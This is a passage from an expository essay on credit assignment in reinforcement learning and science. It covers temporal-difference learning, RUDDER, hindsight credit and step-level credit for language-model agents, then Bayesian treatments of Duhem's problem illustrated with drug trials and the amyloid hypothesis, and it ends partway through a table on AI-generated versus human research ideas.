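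The method is still unbiased, which means that its errors cancel over many projects. Suppose that a project has a 15 percent chance of success just before this stage, which serves as the baseline, and that hurried replications lower the chance to 10 percent on average. Out of 100 such projects, ten succeed and their replications get +0.85 each, while the other 90 get −0.15 each. The average is −0.05, which matches the drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of success. Another baseline would shift the credit of every option at this stage by the same amount, so the differences between options would stay the same.

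But the errors take a long time to cancel. Suppose a better pilot design raises the chance of eventual success from 5 to 6 percent. A learner that looks only at final outcomes would need about 4,200 projects with each design for the difference to reach two standard errors.

### Temporal-difference credit

Temporal-difference learning gives each step the change in the estimate. After every step it revises the estimate for the stage that the project has just left:

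$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Here V(s_t) is the estimate at stage t, r is any reward received on the way to the next stage, and α is the learning rate, which scales each revision. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. In the enzyme project, the errors are +0.10 for the pilot, −0.05 for the replication, +0.35 for the controlled experiment and +0.55 for the confirmatory study. They add up to 0.95 because the intermediate estimates cancel. Temporal-difference learning therefore splits the same amount among the steps that the Monte Carlo method gives in full to each step.

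It is also much less noisy. If a pilot always leaves the estimate at either 15 percent or 1 percent, a learner that compares these estimates needs about 340 projects with each design to detect the better one, and can do so as soon as the pilots end. This advantage depends on accurate estimates. If the new design produces more false positives, a promising pilot no longer means a 15 percent chance, and the learner will prefer the new design for the wrong reason.

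Even with accurate estimates, a useful step can receive negative credit. If the controlled experiment had shown that the enzyme was irrelevant, the estimate would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0 and the experiment would have received −0.10, although it saved the cost of the confirmatory study. An experiment that only reveals whether an idea is right receives no credit on average, because its gains on true ideas offset its losses on false ones. To credit informative experiments, the reward has to include the money and time they save.

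### How the verdict reaches the original idea

In one pass through the project's record, the result of the confirmatory study changes only the estimate for the stage just before it. With α = 0.1, the estimate for projects with a good controlled experiment behind them goes from 0.45 to 0.505 if the study succeeds, or to 0.405 if it fails. The result does not directly change the credit for proposing the idea. The estimate for proposals of this kind rises from 0.05 to 0.06 in either case, because that rise comes entirely from the pilot.

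On the second pass, through the same record or that of a similar project, a tenth of this difference reaches the stage after the replication. On the third pass, a tenth of that reaches the stage after the pilot. The effect first reaches new proposals on the fourth pass, when the difference between success and failure in the first project changes their estimate by only 0.0001. A computer can replay a stored record thousands of times, but a community that learned only from fresh projects would need four of them before any credit reached new proposals. The original researcher benefits only indirectly, when a later proposal of the same kind starts with a higher estimate.

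Eligibility traces speed this up. The learner keeps a mark on every stage that the project has passed through, and the mark fades by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, at each further step. Every new error then updates all the marked stages in proportion to their marks. With no discounting, the credit for step t becomes

$$\delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where δ is the temporal-difference error. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo credit, with the estimate just before each step as the baseline. With λ = 0.9, a single pass raises the estimate for proposals from 0.05 to 0.124.

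| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Monte Carlo credit, baseline 0.05 | One-step credit | Credit with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.95 | +0.10 | +0.74 |
| Muddled replication | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.95 | −0.05 | +0.71 |
| Controlled experiment | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Confirmatory study | 0.45 | 1 | +0.95 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

The muddled replication has positive credit again, because it now shares in the good news that followed. Its credit stays negative only if λ is below about 0.12. Traces also fade over long projects. With λ = 0.9, a step 40 steps before the verdict receives only about 1.5 percent of the final surprise. Pignatelli and colleagues say methods of this family use closeness in time as a stand-in for causation, so routine work just before a success can get more credit than the decision that made it possible.

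### Redistributing the final reward

Long delays worsen the problems of both approaches. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps between action and reward. The tenfold loss at each step of the enzyme project helps show why. They also proved that in Monte Carlo learning, the number of estimates affected by the variance of a delayed reward can grow exponentially.

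Their remedy moves the reward to the steps that made it predictable. A neural network with a memory processes the record of a completed episode from the beginning and predicts the final reward after every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as an immediate reward. In the enzyme project, the proposal would get 0.05 and the later steps would get the same four amounts as under one-step temporal-difference learning, for a total of 1.

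The amounts of credit match, but temporal-difference learning trains each estimate on the next one, whereas RUDDER trains every forecast on the final reward, so a verdict can immediately change the forecast for the proposal. To judge a decision, the learner only has to average the immediate rewards that followed it. Forecasting errors slow learning but don't change which policy is best, because a correction at the end keeps the total equal to the reward the episode earned. A fixed bonus for captured chess pieces could change which policy is best.

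One test of RUDDER was a 20-move game on a grid. Moving up and then right loses 50 points at once but earns 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 points at once, and the remaining 18 moves make no difference. RUDDER learned the right opening exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods with traces, and faster than several forms of reward shaping, which adds interim rewards to guide a learner. The benefit was smaller on 52 Atari video games. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm sped up learning on 32 of them and slowed it on 20, with the clearest gains where rewards came late.

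Applying this to research would run into difficulties that Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe. The forecaster can produce spurious rewards when its prediction shifts even though nothing relevant has happened. It can also overlook an early cause if a later stage carries the same information. A project's final report usually summarizes the earlier work, so the forecaster could predict the verdict from the report alone and give the proposal no credit. Their solution is to show the forecaster only what changed at each step. A more basic obstacle is that the method requires completed episodes. Atari provides millions of frames of play, whereas many outcomes in a research field's record are still pending.

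### Judging decisions in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, asks how likely a choice was before anyone knew the outcome, and how likely it looks afterward. As Pignatelli and colleagues present it, the credit for action a in state s, after a final return of z, is

$$\left(1 - \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, z)}\right) z$$

Suppose that half of all teams with a promising pilot run a hurried replication and half run a careful one. Their eventual success rates are 10 and 20 percent, respectively, which average to the 15 percent estimated at that stage. Only a third of the successful projects had a hurried replication. In a successful project, a hurried replication therefore gets a credit of 1 − (1/2)/(1/3) = −0.5, while a careful one gets 1 − (1/2)/(2/3) = +0.25. A choice that is equally common among successes and failures, such as the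 supplier of the test tubes, gets zero. The hurried replication thus gets negative credit even though the project succeeded, regardless of how long before the final result it took place. Since only one hurried replication in ten ends in success and failures score zero, the average credit for a hurried replication is −0.05, the same as before.

The comparison measures only association, though. If wealthy laboratories run more careful replications and also succeed more often for other reasons, careful replication gets credit that should go to the laboratories' wealth. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from a written record even whether an action helps or hurts on average. Suppose that every project in a laboratory succeeds, and that technicians purify half of the samples, choosing them by appearance but not recording why. Two explanations fit this record equally well. The purified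 samples may have needed purification to succeed, while the others would have succeeded with or without it. In that case, purifying every sample rather than none would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. Alternatively, the purified samples may have been fine anyway, and purification would have ruined the others, so purifying every sample would lower the rate by the same amount.

Language models have made a looser kind of hindsight easier to use. In HCAPO, a 2026 method, a language model reviews an agent's finished attempt and revises the credit for each step. According to *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the HCAPO work found that methods such as group relative policy optimization give inaccurate step-level estimates when rewards are sparse. Zhang cautions that the model's account of what would have happened otherwise is only a prediction.

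### Disagreement about what credit is

The muddled replication has now received +0.95, −0.05, +0.71 and −0.5. Some of the spread comes from noise that would average out, but researchers also disagree about what to measure. Pignatelli and colleagues compare about ten measures of an action's influence and find no agreed definition of credit. In their simplest example, the first move settles the result. A measure based on the expected final return scores the later moves highly, since success follows them. A measure based on the advantage over alternatives gives them zero, since any other move would have done as well. Both lead to the same behavior, but only the second identifies the first move as the one that mattered. They also note that causal measures of influence are the most reliable when conditions change but the hardest to learn from experience.

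Their survey separates three obstacles that people often lump together. One is delay, which can arise because more work is needed, as when the search for the Higgs boson had to wait for an accelerator, or because researchers can only wait, as in a vaccine trial after the last participant has had the last dose. Another is sparsity, where few actions influence the outcome, or success is so rare that most records contain nothing to learn from. Sparsity can occur without delay, as when a laboratory screens 100,000 compounds in a week but has only two successes to study.

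The last obstacle is that many routes may lead to the same outcome. If any of three experiments could have established the enzyme's role, none of them was necessary, and each gets little credit. This does little harm if the goal is only to succeed, since success is then easy to find, but it is a problem for working out which steps were essential, particularly if the learner stops exploring after finding one route and never learns how good the others were.

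### Step-level credit for language-model agents

Much of the recent work on credit assignment comes from developers of language-model agents, who face these problems on tasks with dozens of steps. Estimating the value of each step by rerunning the rest of the task several times would require running tools and rebuilding the environment each time. AgentPRM, a 2025 system that Zhang reviews, instead trains a value model by temporal-difference learning and needs about an eighth as many samples.

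The quality of such value models is a weak point. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary one by sampling alternative actions from the same point in a task, running each to the end several times, and checking whether the model ranked the actions in the order of their actual results. Its rankings were fairly accurate near the end of a task but close to chance for the decisions farthest from the end, and in research the farthest decision is the choice of idea.

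SCALE trains the model to predict the probability that the task will succeed and uses changes in that probability as credit, as in the enzyme project. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it completed 83.8 percent of simulated shopping tasks, compared with 79.7 percent for the best competing method. The gain depended on looking several steps ahead. On a tool-use benchmark with a similar model, the full method scored 51.75 percent. A version without this credit scored 46.25 percent, and a version that used only one-step changes did worse still, at 39.75 percent.

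SCALE also uses its success predictions only if their squared error is smaller than that of a constant guess at the average success rate. This test would be demanding for research ideas, because if 5 percent of them succeed, guessing 5 percent every time gives a mean squared error of only 0.0475. A value model that gives nearly every idea a low chance of success can therefore look accurate and still be useless for assigning credit.

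Other recent methods combine step-level credit with credit for the whole attempt. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the step-level credit when outcomes differ mainly because of the chosen action, and shrinks it when they differ mainly because of later chance events. It would give the choice of pilot design hardly any step-level credit, since the difference between a 5 and a 6 percent chance of success explains only about one two-thousandth of the variance in outcomes. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance between the two according to how improbable the agent's output was, on the theory that decisions matter most where the agent was least certain. That could suit research, where a bold choice of hypothesis probably deserves closer study than a standard assay, but the method would miss confident mistakes.

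All of these tests used tasks that an agent can attempt thousands of times, such as shopping on a simulated website. They support the general approach of crediting each step for the change it makes in the predicted chance of success, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with a few hundred projects that each ran once.

### When the final verdict is too little information

A learner could also skip the interim estimates and rely on collecting enough verdicts. How many it needs depends mainly on how the steps combine. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) studied learning from a fixed set of records. They found that if each step adds its own amount to a final score, seeing only the total multiplies the number of records needed by roughly the number of steps, so a ten-step project needs about ten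 times as many.

If every step has to succeed, the number of projects needed to learn which choices are right can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a project has ten steps with two options each, only one of which is right, and the records come from teams that chose at random. On average, only one project in 1,024 succeeds, and a failure provides almost no information because the mistake could have been at any step. If someone checked each step reliably, a single project would be enough to identify all ten right options. Much laboratory research is similar to this example, because the wrong target, the wrong dose or a faulty assay can each make a project fail. Real teams choose better than at random. If they have an 80 percent chance of being right at each step, about 11 percent of ten-step projects succeed, and a learner can compare those with the failures.

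Assigning credit can be hard even in short projects. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that, for learners that gather their own data, final outcomes are almost as good as step-by-step rewards if a reasonably small body of experience covers all the situations the learner might get into. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, whereas with a reward after each step it grows only with the square of the number of features.

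Intermediate checks help most when the feedback is yes or no. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each episode into equal segments and gave the learner feedback after each one. With yes-or-no feedback, their bound on the learner's regret contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the number of segments rises. If the rewards in an episode can add up to at most 10, the factor is about 148 with one check at the end, 12 with two checks and 3 with five. More checks help because a single answer about a long stretch of work is nearly always the same, whichever option the learner tried. They help much less when the feedback is a numerical total, because the total already reflects small differences.

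Scientific verdicts are mostly yes or no, and usually no, so there is a good case for checking projects along the way, provided the checks add information. A value model trained only on final verdicts can spread their information over the steps more efficiently, but it is still subject to the exponential lower bounds, which apply to any method that learns from those verdicts alone. A positive control adds information because the laboratory runs its assay on a sample with a known effect. If the assay misses the effect, the researchers know there is a fault at that step before the final verdict arrives.

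## Deciding whether a failed test counts against the idea

Many experiments have no positive control, and even a good control misses some faults. When a test fails in either case, the learner has to decide how much to lower its estimate of the idea and how much to attribute the failure to the test.

A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instrument works, the dose is high enough, the sample is pure and the analysis code has no bugs. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but as the French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in the early twentieth century, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Gershman (2018) quotes this passage in *How to never be wrong* and calls the difficulty a credit assignment problem.

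Gershman's main examples are the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. Astronomers had long known that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently blamed the assumption that all the planets were known, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. But there was no Vulcan. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the anomaly without another planet.

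### A failed test in numbers

Probability theory allows a learner to divide the blame. Suppose an idea has a 20 percent chance of being true, and a test has a 60 percent chance of being adequate. An adequate test of a true idea succeeds 90 percent of the time. Every other test succeeds 5 percent of the time, through error or luck. A true idea then fails its test with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44, and a false idea fails with probability 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the idea is true after a failure is

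$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.44}{0.2 \times 0.44 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 0.104$$

Suppose someone audits the test by checking the reagents, measuring the dose and rerunning the code. If the test was adequate, a true idea had a 10 percent chance of failing it, and belief in the idea drops to 2.6 percent. If the test was inadequate, the idea would have failed it 95 percent of the time whether or not it was true, so belief goes back to 20 percent and the outcome is pending again.

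| What the learner knows | Chance that the idea is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One failure, not audited | 10.4% |
| One failure, and an audit finds the test adequate | 2.6% |
| One failure, and an audit finds the test inadequate | 20% |
| Two unaudited failures in unrelated laboratories | 5.1% |
| Two unaudited failures that share any fault in the setup | 9.2% |

It takes three unaudited failures in unrelated laboratories to lower belief as far as one failure of a test known to be adequate. Repeating the test with the same setup is much less useful because every repeat shares any fault in the setup. However often such a test fails, belief never falls below about 9.1 percent.

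A successful second test would raise belief to 56 percent. Averaged over their possible results, a second test in an unrelated laboratory moves belief by 9.5 percentage points and an audit moves it by 8.6. The audit is nearly as informative, and it may take a week when the test takes years. It is also more likely to keep a funder who drops anything below 15 percent from abandoning a good idea. That funder would drop the idea after one unaudited failure, but would pay for another test if an audit found a fault.

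### Why rival theories matter

These calculations assume that the learner knows how often tests are adequate. Nobody has such records for the major theories of physics, but Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, used the same reasoning to argue that scientists who protect a theory from an apparent refutation may be rational.

One of Dorling's cases concerns the Moon, which seems to speed up very slowly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the same data now contradicted the prediction. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Tides slow the rotation, which makes the Moon appear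 to speed up.

Dorling guesses that a typical astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory, T, a probability of 90 percent and the auxiliary assumption, H, a probability of 60 percent. Hardly any rival theory could explain the Moon's motion either. Dorling gives those that could a share r of only 2 percent of the probability belonging to all the rivals. If H is false, the observation is about as likely under T as under its rivals. It is easiest to write the result in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

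$$\text{new odds of } T = \frac{\text{old odds of } T}{1 + r \times \text{old odds of } H}$$

The odds of T fall from 9 to 9/(1 + 0.02 × 1.5), or about 8.7, so its probability falls only from 90 percent to 89.7 percent. The probability of H falls from 60 percent to 0.3 percent.

H loses more probability than T mainly because r is small, not because H started out less probable. Even if H starts at 99 percent and T at 90, T falls to 75 percent and H to 16.5. With the same starting probabilities and r = 1, meaning that every rival predicts the observation, T would fall to about 8 percent. Dorling puts Karl Marx's theory in roughly this position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline in the long run, but they improved, as nearly every rival theory predicted. Marx also couldn't easily give up the auxiliary assumptions, because the prediction of a revolution depended on them.

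Most research ideas are more like Marx's theory than Newton's in this respect. When a drug or a change to a training method shows no effect in a test, the main rival hypothesis is that it has none, which predicts the null result very well. The researcher therefore can't use the astronomers' defense unless there was good reason to doubt the test.

### Strevens's alternative

Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that Dorling's calculation mixes two effects. An observation that contradicts the combination of T and H lowers the probability of both, but it may also be evidence about either one for other reasons. Strevens wanted to measure only the damage done by ruling out the combination. In the version that Gershman presents, if T and H are independent beforehand, the new probability of T is

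$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{1 - P(H)}{1 - P(H)\,P(T)}\,P(T)$$

where E is the observation. The formula needs only the two starting probabilities, so nobody has to estimate how well the rivals explain the data. A confident theory paired with a doubtful auxiliary loses little, and a doubtful theory paired with a trusted auxiliary loses a lot. For the Moon, it lowers T from 90 to 78 percent and H from 60 to 13 percent.

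Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the simplification behind this formula is much stronger than it looks. The algebra supports them, because the formula holds only if the observation is as likely when T is false as when T is true and H is false. In Dorling's model of the Moon, this means setting r = 1, as if every rival to Newton's theory had predicted the Moon's behavior. The Moon example, the most famous in this literature, is an exception to the simplification, though Gershman describes such exceptions as probably rare.

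For an ordinary null result, however, the simplification is nearly correct. In the numerical example above, Strevens's formula gives 9.1 percent after an unaudited failure, and the exact answer is 10.4 percent. The two differ only because an adequate test sometimes misses a true effect. Dorling's method is better for a strange observation that few theories predict, while Strevens's is a good shortcut when an experiment finds no effect. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two methods and favors Dorling's overall.

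### Does the calculation justify the blame?

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) raises a more basic objection to both methods. Dorling starts with the historical fact that astronomers blamed the auxiliary assumption, then finds probabilities that lead to the same conclusion. Mayo compares this to a homework problem. If T and H trade places in all of these probabilities, including those of the observation when one of them is false, the same theorem puts the blame on Newton's theory. The calculation therefore reconstructs the astronomers' judgment without showing that it was justified. Mayo also questions the 90 percent probability assigned to Newton's theory, since it leaves only 10 percent for all the alternatives, including those nobody had thought of.

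Mayo's own approach relies on severe tests. A claim passes a severe test if the test finds no error in it but would very probably have found one if it existed. An anomaly counts against a theory only once the auxiliary assumptions have passed such tests. To blame an auxiliary assumption, scientists likewise need a severe test showing that it is false, and until they have one they should leave the question open. On this view, the Moon's motion gave astronomers no grounds to condemn Newton's theory. It also didn't show by itself that H was almost certainly false, although Dorling's 0.3 percent implies that it did. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) also argues that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions separately and use the results to decide where to look for the error, without using Bayesian methods.

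Dorling shows that the astronomers need not have been dogmatic, and that their reaction depended on how badly the rival theories did. Mayo is right that this doesn't show whether their starting probabilities were reasonable. Her objection is weaker when the probabilities come from records. A laboratory that has audited 200 of its past tests and found 120 of them adequate can defend a starting probability of 60 percent that a test is adequate, but no such count exists for theories of gravity.

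The practical advice is also much the same. Mayo would ask for a severe test of the auxiliary assumptions, such as an audit. The disagreement matters mainly when an audit is impossible. A learner following Mayo would treat an unaudited failure as a pending outcome, while a Bayesian learner would lower its belief to 10.4 percent. With reasonable records of how often tests are adequate, the Bayesian policy seems better because it uses the information in thousands of unaudited failures.

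### Drug trials that may not have tested the drug's mechanism

Pharmaceutical companies have tried to count how often this problem arises. Pfizer reviewed 44 programs that reached a decision in phase II, the stage of clinical trials that usually gives the first real evidence of whether a drug helps patients. The decisions dated from 2005 to 2009, and only 32 percent were positive (Kelly and West, 2020, *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics*).

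*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes three conditions that a fair test of a drug's mechanism must meet. Enough of the drug must reach its intended site of action and stay there long enough, it must bind to its target there, and the binding must change the target's activity enough to matter. In 43 percent of cases, Pfizer could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the mechanism.

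Later accounts differ about what the 43 percent refers to. Unwin, Challis and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, describe it as a share of the failures, which would be about 13 programs. As a share of all 44 programs, it would be 19. Kelly and West say that nearly all of the terminated programs failed to test the mechanism adequately, which is hard to reconcile with either number. In all three versions, Pfizer paid for many trials that taught it little about the ideas behind them.

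Some of the missing measurements are feasible. Unwin and colleagues cite a 1992 study that scanned the brains of fewer than 15 people to measure how much antipsychotic drugs occupy a certain dopamine receptor. The drugs work when they occupy 60 to 80 percent of these receptors, and cause movement problems above that range. If a new drug of this type fails in a trial and scans show that it occupied only 30 percent of the receptors, the dose was probably too low. If it occupied 70 percent, the failure counts heavily against the drug.

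The same authors estimate that a small mechanistic study costs $2 million to $5 million and that a phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, costs $100 million to $300 million. They point out that a $5 million study returns forty times its cost if it prevents a $200 million failure. A study with a 2.5 percent chance of preventing such a failure would therefore break even. This calculation leaves out the good drugs that might be abandoned because of a misleading small study, and Unwin and colleagues acknowledge that studies of this size carry a high risk of both false positives and false negatives.

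It is less clear that checking a drug's mechanism raises success rates. Kelly and West cite an analysis of 1,079 cancer drugs in which 24 percent of those developed with biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect) succeeded, compared with 6 percent of the others. But biomarkers are easiest to find where scientists already understand the biology, and drugs for those diseases would probably do better anyway. AstraZeneca's success rate rose from 4 to 19 percent after it adopted stricter rules of this kind. *Six decades of evidence* notes that the company also changed how it chose targets, selected patients and assessed safety, so the effect of each change is unknown. The stronger argument for these checks is that they make failures informative, whether or not they raise success rates.

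*Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery*, a review of drugs that act on a large family of cell-surface receptors, warns against assuming that an unmeasured step was the one that failed. Developers of drugs for one of these receptors, CCR9, never measured whether the drugs occupied it in the lining of the gut. A reviewer can record that this step is untested, but can't conclude that it caused the drugs' failure. In the numerical example, a failed test raises the chance that the test was inadequate only from 40 to 45 percent.

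### The amyloid hypothesis

According to the amyloid hypothesis, Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Removing the fragment, or preventing its production, should then slow the disease. For a long time, drug trials gave this idea little support. *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* counted 244 compounds of all kinds in trials between 2002 and 2012. Only one, memantine, won approval, and it treats symptoms and doesn't target amyloid.

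The early failures were weak evidence against the hypothesis because many of the trials tested it badly. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* (2014) found that for most of the drugs it examined, nobody had shown that the drug acted on its target in patients. One of them, tramiprosate, was supposed to stop amyloid-beta from clumping, but the evidence for this was weak and other laboratories had not replicated it.

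Supporters of the hypothesis offered several explanations for the failures, and later trials tested most of them. One explanation was that the trials had enrolled the wrong patients. Brain scans suggested that about a quarter of the patients with mild disease in the first large trials of solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid-beta, had no amyloid buildup. Its maker, Eli Lilly, ran another trial limited to patients with evidence of amyloid. It also failed, in 2016.

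Another explanation was timing, since amyloid builds up for many years before symptoms appear. The A4 trial gave solanezumab for about four and a half years to people who had amyloid but no symptoms. In 2023 its investigators reported that the drug had not slowed the participants' decline. A different approach was to block an enzyme needed to make amyloid-beta. Verubecestat was a good test of this approach because it clearly acted on its target, cutting amyloid-beta in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60 percent. It didn't help patients with mild to moderate disease, and in a trial of patients at an earlier stage of the disease, those on the drug did worse than those on placebo.

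The best-supported explanation was that the drugs attacked the wrong form of amyloid or removed too little of it. Solanezumab binds to single dissolved molecules and does little to the solid plaques, while lecanemab and donanemab clear them. In the Clarity AD trial, reported in 2022, 1,795 people with early disease took lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, the lecanemab group worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66, a difference of 27 percent. A 2023 trial of donanemab found a 29 percent difference on the same scale and a larger one in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, which gives some support to the timing explanation too. Donanemab cleared the plaques in about three quarters of patients. Gantenerumab, a similar antibody, cleared them in only about a quarter, and its two large trials found no significant benefit.

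These results support the claim that clearing plaques early slows the decline somewhat, which is narrower than the original hypothesis. Patients kept getting worse even after the drugs had removed most of their plaques, so amyloid may start the disease without driving its later course. Doctors disagree about whether a patient would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Lecanemab also caused brain swelling in about one patient in eight, so some participants may have guessed they were on the drug, which could have affected their scores.

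A generator that proposed several treatment ideas based on the amyloid hypothesis should therefore receive a separate reward for each, rather than one for the whole hypothesis. Verubecestat's failures count against lowering amyloid-beta production once the disease has begun, and solanezumab's count against removing the dissolved form. Neither drug's failures count much against clearing plaques.

### When a defense is reasonable

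When Le Verrier proposed them, Neptune and Vulcan were equally good explanations for planetary orbits that didn't match predictions. Astronomers could test both explanations because Le Verrier's calculations showed where to look for each planet. Some defenses of the amyloid hypothesis were useful in the same way. The claim that trials had enrolled patients without amyloid led researchers to scan patients before enrollment, and the claim that drugs had removed too little plaque led them to develop drugs that removed more. Expecting a defense to lead to a new test is close to Lakatos's requirement that adjustments to a theory should predict new facts.

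When an idea fails several tests, blaming a different fault each time is much less convincing than blaming one fault for all the failures. Suppose an idea with a 20 percent chance of being true fails four tests, and a test without faults would certainly have detected a true effect. If a single fault with a prior probability of 30 percent would explain all four failures, the idea still has a 7 percent chance of being true. If each failure needs its own independent fault with a probability of 30 percent, the chance of all four faults occurring is less than 1 percent, and the idea's chance of being true falls to 0.2 percent.

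Aducanumab, another antibody that clears plaques, shows how hard it is to judge an explanation made after the results are in. In 2019 Biogen stopped two trials with the same design because an interim analysis predicted failure. Fuller data then showed 22 percent slower decline on the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. Biogen argued that fewer patients in the negative trial had received the full dose for long enough. The US Food and Drug Administration granted the drug accelerated approval in 2021, although its outside advisers had judged the evidence insufficient. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would discontinue the drug. The results for lecanemab and donanemab have since made Biogen's explanation more believable, but in 2019 the positive trial could just as easily have been the misleading one.

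People who look hard enough for a fault will usually find one. In the numerical example, belief returns to 20 percent if an audit finds the test inadequate. But if the auditors also find "faults" in half of the adequate tests, that finding should raise belief only to 13.4 percent. If they find faults in every failed test, the audit provides no information and belief should stay at 10.4 percent. The same auditors should also examine successes. About 13 percent of the successes in this example come from inadequate tests, and a learner that audits only its failures will keep all the credit for them.

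As a simple safeguard, supporters can state before the trial how likely it is to be adequate and which measurements would show that it wasn't. For an amyloid drug, they might name the share of plaque it has to remove. If they say the trial is 90 percent likely to be adequate, and it fails without any of the faults they listed, they are committed to lowering an idea's probability from 20 percent to 4.6 percent. This holds even if the measurements can't rule out a fault, because they gave the 90 percent estimate themselves.

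## Experiments that separate ideas from their execution

An audit checks one test at a time for faults. Researchers can also approach Duhem's problem statistically, by having several executors test the same idea or one executor test several ideas.

### A model of the score

Suppose that executor j tests idea i and the result receives a score. The simplest model treats the score as a sum of three parts:

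$$y_{ij} = m_i + e_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here m_i is the idea effect, which represents idea i's merit on the scale of the score. The executor effect e_j is how much executor j raises or lowers every score, and ε_ij is noise from everything else, such as the random seed of a training run or a reviewer's mood.

Let the idea effects have a variance of 1, and let the executor and the noise together have a variance of 3. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from the ideas. For an average over n independent executions, it is

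$$\frac{1}{1 + 3/n}$$

A score from one execution has a reliability of 0.25, and an average over nine executions has a reliability of 0.75. If an idea scores 2 points above average in one execution, the best guess is that it is 0.5 points better than the average idea. If it averages 2 points above over nine executions, the best guess is 1.5 points.

Nine runs help this much only if nine different executors carry them out. Suppose that executors account for 2 of the 3 units of variance and noise for the other 1:

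| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| A different executor for each idea, one run | 0.25 |
| A different executor for each idea, nine runs by that executor | 0.32 |
| Nine different executors for each idea, one run each | 0.75 |
| The same executor for all ideas, one run per idea | 0.50 |
| The same executor for all ideas, nine runs per idea | 0.90 |

When one executor tests all the ideas, any executor effect they share cancels out of the comparison. This design seems best under a model that assumes the executor is equally good with every idea. If a laboratory handles cell cultures well and mice badly, its ideas about mice will look worse than they are, however often it repeats the tests. This effect, which matters a great deal, is what statisticians call an interaction between idea and executor.

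The best way to divide a fixed number of executions among ideas depends on the question. If effects are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 from ideas and 3 from execution, then testing 100 ideas once each and picking the top scorer gives, on average, an idea 1.25 points better than the mean. Testing 25 ideas four times each gives one 1.49 points better, even though there are fewer ideas to choose from. For comparing the averages of two groups of ideas, however, it is better to test each idea only once. When a group's N executions are spread over ideas tested n times each, the variance of its average is (n + 3)/N, which is lowest when n = 1. But with one execution per idea, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the ideas, since a total variance of 4 could be 1 from ideas and 3 from execution, or the reverse.

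### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared ideas from human experts with ideas from a language model by having each idea executed once. The ideas came from their earlier study of natural language processing, which is about getting computers to handle human language. Expert reviewers in that study read only the written proposals and rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas.

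In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from the model and 19 from experts. The organizers randomly assigned each researcher an idea from their preferred topics, without telling them where it came from. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper and submitted it with the code. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

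As controls, the reviewers also scored faithfulness to the original idea and code quality. Faithfulness averaged 6.42 out of 10 for the AI ideas and 6.48 for the human ones, and code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. This makes it unlikely that the AI ideas simply got worse executors. The people who executed the AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, but reported knowing the topic somewhat better.

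| Average score, 1–10 | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, executed | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
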